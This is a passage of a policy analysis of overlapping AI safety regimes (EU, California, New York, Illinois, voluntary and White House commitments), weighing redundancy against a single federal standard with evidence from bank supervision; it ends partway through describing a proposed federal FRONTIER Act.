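# Gaps, conflicts and duplicate demands among overlapping AI safety regimes

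## The laws and promises a frontier AI developer answers to

An AI safety regime here means a set of duties, with its own source and overseer, under which AI companies assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The duties may come from a law, an agreement or a public promise. Most regimes date from 2024 or later. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have a law. Government bodies in Britain and the United States test models by agreement with the companies that build them, and the companies have also signed several sets of voluntary commitments.

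The regimes developed separately, and they overlap. People disagree about whether this is good. Some think each extra regime catches something the others miss, some would replace them all with a single standard, and some would keep them all but have each overseer accept paperwork prepared for the others.

Take a developer in San Francisco with a few billion dollars of yearly revenue. It sells its newest model to customers in California, New York, Illinois, the EU and the UK, and it has signed every voluntary commitment on offer. In February 2027 its obligations look roughly like this:

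- The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, gets the company's safety framework, a report on the model, and notice of any serious incident.
- The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) gets a summary every three months of the risks from the company's own internal use of its models, and a report of any critical safety incident.
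- A new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services gets much the same summaries and incident reports, plus a list of the company's owners and a share of the office's running costs.
- Illinois has its own transparency and reporting duties, and from 2028 the company must pay for an independent audit every year.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gets whatever access the company has agreed to give. No law compels any.
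- The White House has the company's promise of an internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and a set of minimum standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both close to this case. The table gives the overseer, start date and penalty for each regime.

| Regime | Overseer | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | AI Office | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
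| California SB 53 | Cal OES takes filings; attorney general sues | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | January 1, 2027; audits January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
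| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | None | May 2024 | None |
| Testing agreements | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI in the US | 2023 (UK), 2024 (US) | None |
| White House Accord | Super Intelligence Force | September 29, 2026 | None |
| Paris Call | None | November 9, 2026 | None |

### Training compute and safety frameworks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training runs text through the model and adjusts each weight to slightly improve the next prediction. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with a trillion weights and fifteen trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25.

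Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. It is a rough sign of capability, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and the EU at 10^25. The model in the example would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but fall 10% short of California's threshold. A little more compute could push it over, because California also counts what the developer later uses for fine-tuning or other material modifications.

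A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks work as a series of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets the level at which it counts as dangerous. It describes the tests it will run before release. If a model reaches that level, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the weights. The framework also specifies who in the company makes that decision. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

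State lawmakers then built on the practice. According to the legislative findings in both the California and New York acts, the major developers already produce these frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them disclose enough. The resulting laws are unusual because neither sets a maximum level of risk for a model. Each company sets its own limit, publishes it, and faces a penalty for breaking it. A company may also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days, and neither act sets a standard for the justification.

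### The four laws

The EU AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. All such providers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft, and test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would.

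Those duties began on August 2, 2025, and models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Its fines can be far larger than any in the American laws. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

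The Act's duties are general, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting them. A company that signs the safety and security chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each covered model. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Much of what signers file stays with the regulator, with public summaries where the risks make them necessary, whereas the American states put more weight on publication.

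California came first among them with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. His office presented the law as a set of "commonsense guardrails" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

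California's SB 53 divides developers into two tiers, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Both must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report four kinds of critical safety incident. Neither may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

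Only large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Large developers must also add summaries of their risk assessments to each transparency report and send Cal OES quarterly summaries on internal use.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. If an employee works on the risk of critical safety incidents, a developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

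The clause that allows fines of up to $1 million mentions only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act states no fine for failing to do so. The definitions of the two tiers may also change, because the California Department of Technology must review them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and recommend any changes to the legislature.

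Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she had already agreed with the legislature on changes that would align the act with California's. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026.

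The amendments also settle the start date, on which published accounts differ. The first version was to take effect 90 days after it became law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) changes this to January 1, 2027, and the law firm Davis Polk gives the same date.

Large parts of the amended act repeat SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. The differences are mostly about supervision:

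- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten framework topics. California asks only how it "approaches" them.
- It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and a missing or false statement costs $1,000 a day.
- Large developers pay for the new office between them, in shares that the Department of Financial Services sets.
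- The office can write rules, and may consider new reporting requirements, such as information on what happened after an incident. Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53.

New York requires incident reports sooner than California does. Its amended act has no whistleblower provisions and exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most law firms date the signing to July 6, but Latham & Watkins dates it to July 7. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws "very similar" in scope and substance, with one prominent exception. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts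 AI Safety Law* that neither of the other states goes that far. The act also strengthens internal whistleblower reporting and bars cities and counties from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 315 takes effect in two stages. Most of it starts on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini places the framework and audit duties in the second stage, and Latham & Watkins dates the audit duty to January 1, 2028. A developer that already publishes a framework under California's SB 53 will notice little change in 2027. The audit will be a new duty, because SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to have anyone check its compliance.

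Lawyers disagree about whether the three acts amount to a single framework. Levi and colleagues see an emerging "patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the acts "essentially a national framework". I think each description fits a different part of the law, since the acts share definitions and main documents but have separate filings, fees and enforcers. Congress could displace all three, which lawyers call preemption, and a draft House proposal would do so for three years, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

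### The voluntary commitments

The oldest shared promise still in use is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise not to develop or deploy such a model goes further than anything in the state laws. But no one oversees the commitments, and a company that ignores them faces only embarrassment.

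Testing agreements are more practical. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Under an earlier name, CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model. Britain has no frontier AI statute, so the institute provides most of the British AI safety oversight that the San Francisco developer faces.

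On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that sets up a voluntary framework between federal agencies and developers of "covered frontier models", as described in Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order may affect release dates. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for up to thirty days of government access in their timelines.

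The White House Accord followed on September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists its signers as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The four commitments cover internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its makers intend, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside evaluation, and a board-level committee that reviews progress. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the standards are voluntary.

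The Accord originally had no dates either. The companies agreed on some in early December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could fully meet its commitment to hire one by signing a contract on December 31.

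A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the Accord. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar trouble. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. It has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, so the developer in the example may soon have one more place to send an incident report.

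The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest of these commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

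Laws and promises are less separate than they appear in the table. SB 53 requires a large developer to keep any voluntary commitment it writes into its published framework, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A materially false public claim to have met the Accord's standards could also matter in court if it concerned catastrophic risk. A promise made only in a White House statement has no such consequence by itself.

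### Gaps, conflicts and duplicate demands

Overlap of this kind can go wrong in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A gap is a model, company or event that no regime covers, though each might be expected to. Suppose a small company trains a model with 10^24 operations, largely on the outputs of a stronger model, and the new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. Its training compute is below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates the model individually, or the company has made promises of its own, none of these regimes requires anyone to assess that danger.

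Two demands conflict when a company cannot meet both, or when meeting one defeats the purpose of the other. For example, a federal agency's contract might forbid a developer to reveal anything about its tests of a model, while state law requires a public summary of them. California's SB 53 gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. New York's amended act has no such clause, but it lets a developer make redactions that national security or other law requires. That would resolve many cases, though perhaps not those where a contract requires secrecy only for commercial reasons.

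A duplicate demand is a duty to produce much the same information or work again for a second regime. For example, California and New York both ask a large developer, in the same words, to summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The schedules can differ, because California lets the developer specify another reasonable one, while New York's office has to agree to it. The duties under both acts are cumulative with those under other laws, so sending a summary to Cal OES does not discharge the duty in New York.

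## The case that more regimes catch more

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau published "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", which defended redundancy in government when most experts on public administration regarded it as waste. The paper opens with a flight Landau was on, during which the pilot announced a mechanical failure soon after take-off but landed safely. The pilot later told him that something had been wrong with the rudder and that he had made up for it with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought governments could compensate for failures in the same way.

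Reformers of the time wanted each public task to belong to one agency, with no overlap. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* quotes Landau calling this a "cardinal doctrine" of his field. But a government without any overlap works only if every part works. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on Landau's paper, gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step succeeds 99% of the time. The whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

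In a 1973 article that Doran also quotes, Landau supposes that a system fails once in 100 tries. If a second, independent system can do the same job, both will fail together once in 10,000 tries. With a third, all three will fail together once in a million. Each backup costs about as much as the one before but makes total failure a hundred times rarer, so Landau thought a fairly small amount of duplication could be worth paying for.

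He also thought duplication helped people discover their mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he recommends running several competing strategies separately but at the same time, treating each as an experiment. An organization with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. For example, if only one agency reads a developer's risk assessment and finds it adequate, nobody learns whether a second reader would have disagreed.

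### The arithmetic of two overseers

Suppose two regulators each miss one serious event in five, and their misses are independent, so one missing an event doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. Then both miss 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 of serious events. A third independent regulator with the same miss rate would reduce this to 1 in 125.

This takes a lot for granted. Both regulators must have authority over the event, and whichever one notices it must be able to do something about it alone. Adding the second regulator must not make the first less careful. The hardest assumption to satisfy is independence. In general, the share of events that both regulators miss is the share the first one misses, multiplied by the share of *those* that the second one misses too:

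| Of the events the first regulator misses, the second also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One in five (independence) | 1 in 25 |
| Half | 1 in 10 |
| All | 1 in 5 |

The bottom row shows what happens if both regulators rely on the same company report and that report omits the event. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose engines all failed at once in a cloud of volcanic ash.

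Misses can also be correlated when the regulators share no information, because some events are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all serious events are obvious and nobody misses them, while each regulator misses two in five of the rest. Each still misses one event in five overall, but both miss the same 8% of events, twice as many as the simple calculation predicts.

Even so, 8% is a lot better than 20%. Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's, argued that backups don't have to be completely independent to make a system more reliable, as Doran notes. The top row of the table shows a better result than independence would give. Two regulators with different blind spots can together miss nothing, even if neither is especially good. So the more the regimes differ, the stronger the case that having more of them catches more.

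The calculation leaves out false alarms, which also add up. If each regulator wrongly investigates one in 20 harmless events, two independent regulators will together investigate almost one in ten.

### What each law added

The three state laws share a lot of text, but each state added something. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes them as what appears to be a deliberately coordinated set, in which California supplied transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois an outside audit. This account is slightly oversimplified, since California's law already required incident reports.

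California's most distinctive contribution is its protection for whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, finds such protections in most of them, but not in New York's RAISE Act or the Seoul commitments. These protections matter because most of what a state knows about a developer comes from the developer. An employee who reports a danger that the company left out of its filings gives the authorities a second source that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first.

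New York added a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* lists this and California's whistleblower provisions among the key differences between the two states' laws that remained after New York's amendments. A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of acting while they can still limit the damage, though it doesn't reveal any event the company would otherwise have hidden. New York's new office may matter more than the deadline because it has the power to write rules.

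The Illinois audit goes further than either, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, while a regulator reading its safety framework learns only what the promises were. CSIS traces the history of the audit requirement. New York's bill originally required third-party evaluation, but its sponsors dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois then enacted one. If California's law had been the only one, no state would now require a developer to hire an outside auditor.

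A requirement added by one state can also have effects elsewhere. A large developer has one safety framework for the whole company, so an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois will examine the same practices that California and New York regulate. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies did with the EU's data protection law.

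Much of the EU's contribution, by contrast, lies outside what the states cover. CSIS concludes that the EU regime applies to more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. For example, the EU regime counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as risks, while the state laws are mostly about catastrophes. The AI Office may therefore be the only one of these regulators with a duty to look for an AI-run manipulation campaign that kills nobody. The EU law fills a valuable gap there, but having several independent regulators doesn't improve the odds of catching the campaign if only one of them is looking for it.

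### Early laws as experiments

Another argument for having several regimes is that nobody yet knows which rules work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who respond to AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks.

The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and later lawmakers can use the results. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and according to the report, California's experience could inform federal policy too.

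They write that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some of the people involved have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, another is at Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. This is no reason to dismiss their argument, but it is relevant because they recommend an approach that trusts developers to design their own practices.

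CSIS makes a related defense of the states as test beds. Legislators have tried a range of approaches, and the bills that became law were the moderate ones that stayed close to what companies already did. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. Congress could learn from this record without having to make every mistake itself. But the record mostly shows which bills can pass, and the states are a poor experiment for testing whether the laws prevent any harm.

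Landau wanted competing strategies to run separately, with controls, so that people could tell which one worked. The state AI laws, however, apply to the same few companies at the same time. If serious incidents become rarer in 2028, it will be very hard to tell whether California's disclosures, New York's office or the Illinois audit caused the decline, or whether the developers would have improved anyway. Some comparisons will be easier, such as whether the New York office receives reports of events that Cal OES never hears about.

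The test-bed argument also doesn't support permanent overlap. CSIS wants Congress to borrow the states' best ideas for a federal law, and says the state experiments could provide the blueprint for one that displaces the state laws. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want a single standard once the experiments have run long enough.

### Two examiners, one bank

The best evidence on overlapping overseers comes from banking. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses a US rule under which federal and state regulators take turns examining the same banks.

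A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners visit the bank, read its loan files, meet its managers and give it a rating from 1 (best) to 5. A bad rating has consequences, such as higher premiums for deposit insurance. State and federal examiners are normally hard to compare because banks can choose their charter, and a shaky bank might choose the regulator it expects to be more lenient. But after a 1994 law aimed at reducing paperwork, federal agencies began to accept state examinations in place of their own in alternate rounds. Each turn lasts 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size and not on how the bank is doing. The researchers could therefore compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank.

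The working-paper version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners were much tougher:

- They made 62% of all downgrades, and state examiners made 38%. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%.
- State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed what their federal colleagues had done.
- The gap was largest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.
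- Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital. Some of these numbers began to move in the two quarters before the federal team arrived.

The examiners were applying the same rules to the same banks. Two regulators with identical rulebooks can therefore reach different judgments, which gives some support to the view that a second overseer adds something. The state AI laws could likewise work differently in practice even where their wording is the same.

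The pattern of the differences is less encouraging for Landau's argument, which works best if each overseer catches some things that the other misses. Agarwal and colleagues found one side systematically tougher, and they stress that the two did not take turns being tougher. If the lenient examiner mostly catches what the strict one would have caught anyway, a second examination adds little. It may even do harm, since Agarwal and colleagues argue that sharing oversight dilutes the stricter regulator's control.

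They also studied the start of the turn-taking, before which both regulators had overseen each bank in every period. The researchers followed banks for eight quarters before and after the change, and compared them with similar national banks and thrifts whose supervision had stayed much the same. The banks that moved to turn-taking got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital relative to their assets, so supervision did get softer when each bank went from two overseers at a time to one. This is the study's closest thing to a direct test of overlap, and it supports the view that more overseers catch more. But a tough federal examiner working alone every year might have done just as well, and the comparison can't separate the effect of losing a second examiner from the effect of losing the stricter one.

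The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, objected to the whole study. In a letter to the researchers about an earlier draft, CSBS (2012) said they had misunderstood how examinations work. It said that federal and state examiners share their findings and often attend the same meetings, and that a harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. It described the tension between federal and state examiners as "productive", a check on both laxity and overzealousness.

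Agarwal and colleagues had no list of every problem at every bank, so they could not measure what share federal or state examiners missed. But banks were more likely to get into severe trouble later if federal examiners had rated them worse than state examiners had, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. This indirect evidence suggests that the federal examiners were often seeing real problems, though the researchers say that a causal reading would need further assumptions.

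The reasons for the states' leniency may matter most for AI. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation. State examiners were softer partly because they cared about the local economy, with local unemployment having the largest effect, and partly because their departments lacked money and skilled staff. Similarly, California's officials could find it harder than officials in Illinois or Brussels to be strict with companies that employ many Californians, which would be a reason to want a regulator somewhere else as well. A lack of money and skilled staff could affect regulators in any of these places.

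### Acting on what they notice

Having a second overseer doesn't guarantee that problems are corrected in time. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, had two federal overseers when it collapsed in 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. According to a congressional investigation that Agarwal and colleagues cite, inconsistent oversight by the two delayed corrective action. CSBS disputes the example because the Office of Thrift Supervision was the bank's only regulator for most of its life and the FDIC had just a backup role, but on either account the backup failed when it was needed.

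Overseers may also leave the work to each other. In a model that Doran summarizes, the political scientist Michael Ting assumed that agencies choose their effort strategically. He found that duplication improved reliability only if each agency had a moderate chance of success and effort required few resources. When the agencies already shared the legislature's goals, adding another could make the whole system less reliable, at least until there were many of them. Reading an incident report from an AI developer takes little work, but investigating one takes engineers, lawyers and possibly years, so a small state office might reasonably hope that the AI Office in Brussels will do it.

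More regimes catch more only if the overseers notice different things and act on what they notice. Under the state laws, noticing and acting can be separate jobs. Cal OES receives the incident reports, for instance, but only the attorney general can sue. Suppose each regulator notices four in five serious events, as before, but acts on only half of those. Each then lets 60% of events pass without a response, and two regulators, even if fully independent, let 36% pass. It would take four such regulators to do better than one that noticed just as much and always acted.

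## The case for a single standard

If a second overseer mostly repeats the first one's work, a developer pays for compliance twice with little gain in safety. In January 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published an argument that New York had created this problem. Governor Hochul had presented the RAISE Act as a step toward a unified national framework because it closely follows California's law. Omaar, in *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, replied that the two laws are still separate, even though they are nearly identical. Both use the same revenue test to identify large developers, so they bind the same firms, but meeting one state's requirements doesn't satisfy the other's.

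New York also has a shorter reporting deadline, ownership disclosures and fees. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research into administration, but gives no figures. None of these differences makes the two laws conflict. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The burden is the extra filings, the fees and the time lawyers spend checking small differences in wording.

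Omaar also argues that separate state laws make it harder to improve the rules. On this view, either California's law is inadequate or New York's added requirements are unnecessary, so one state has written a mistake into law, and the country has no orderly way to correct it. The argument assumes that one set of rules is best and that a single legislature would find it sooner, which people who value state experiments doubt.

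The past year's record partly contradicts Omaar. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, compared California's act with the New York bill as it stood that October. The New York bill set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, against 50 in California, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. In March 2026, New York amended its law to adopt California's definition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. States can evidently remove differences without help from Congress, though they can also create new ones, as Illinois did with its audit requirement.

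CCIA (2026) reported on December 1 that nearly every state with an active legislative session that year had introduced AI bills, and it called for a consistent national approach. Many of the bills concern chatbots, watermarks or digital replicas of people, so their number is a poor measure of the burden of the three frontier safety acts. CCIA also objects to some of the duties themselves, and argued in 2025 that mandatory audits would add inflexible costs "without increasing safety". A single federal law that required audits would end the duplication but would not address that objection.

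### The constitutional objection

Some opponents of the state laws think the Constitution already forbids many of them. It gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have held that this implies a limit on the states: they may not unduly burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, apply this doctrine to AI on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. They find three limits in the case law. A state may not discriminate against outsiders, which few AI bills do. It may not impose costs on interstate trade that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. And it may not regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders, though some commentators think this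 is now only one factor in weighing costs against benefits.

In the leading recent case, decided in 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though the ban affected farmers in other states. The Court pointed out that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate part of them for California, or stop selling there. Compliance costs alone did not make the law unconstitutional. But six justices wanted to keep the test that weighs costs against benefits, and four of them would have struck the ban down. Lower courts still use the doctrine. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales in other states.

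AI developers have a better argument than the farmers in one respect. A farmer can set aside part of a herd for California, but a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't set aside a California version of it. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a company could face liability in New York without doing business there if someone else used its model for a service in the state.

Their argument is weaker against the laws the states actually enacted. They made it before California's SB 53 became law and before New York narrowed its act, and they worry most about startups, which have few lawyers and can't easily pass on their costs. But the state acts apply only to frontier developers, and most of the duties apply only to large ones. Large developers can absorb the cost of a few more documents, and the acts don't require them to change the model itself. After the pork case, I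 doubt a court would find this burden clearly excessive.

Even a court victory wouldn't produce a single standard, because judges can strike down a state law but can't write a national one to replace it.

### Why it takes an act of Congress

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws the statute preempts. Courts can also infer preemption, for example where a company cannot obey both laws or where Congress has taken over a whole field. Many federal laws set only a minimum, and states may add to it. For a single standard, the federal rule must also be a maximum, at least for the subjects it covers.

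An executive order can direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them, but it can't override a state law by itself. On December 11, 2025, President Trump therefore ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened some of those states' federal broadband money. The task force still has to persuade a judge, so the order depends partly on the constitutional argument above.

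Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* identifies Colorado as the test case. Colorado has since replaced its law on algorithmic bias with milder requirements. But the order did little to discourage frontier safety laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

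### The attempts in Congress

Congress has considered preemption several times since 2025. The table also includes the December order for comparison.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | New federal duties for developers | Outcome or latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year pause, later cut to five | None | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure over funding | None | State frontier acts still stand |
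| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Ask Congress to preempt | Left to Congress | Not law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws specifically regulating AI development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Discussion draft; its safety part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ban on certain state duties for frontier developers | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders | In committee; sponsor is revising it |
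| Senate talks, September 2026 | Override state AI laws | Duty of care; government could block models | No text by mid-September |

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November 2025. The White House published its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026. The law firm Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, describes them as covering seven priorities and places them alongside a wider strategy of using preemption to reduce fragmentation.

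The Great American AI Act was the first of these proposals to include substantial duties in return for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4. It borrows heavily from the state acts, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out several changes. Companies would normally have 15 days to report incidents, as in California, instead of the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. Federally licensed independent organizations would check whether a company follows its safety framework and whether its efforts are adequate to address catastrophic risks.

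CAISI, the federal testing body, would run this system, and its yearly funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier acts and preempt California's law on training data summaries and part of its watermarking law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting.

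State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential filings and enforce the federal rules. The sponsors say this means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The study of bank examiners gives that claim some support, since enforcers of identical rules reached different judgments. But shared enforcement doesn't help with an event that the federal rules leave out, because every enforcer would be applying the same rules.

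On July 23 the sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Every developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
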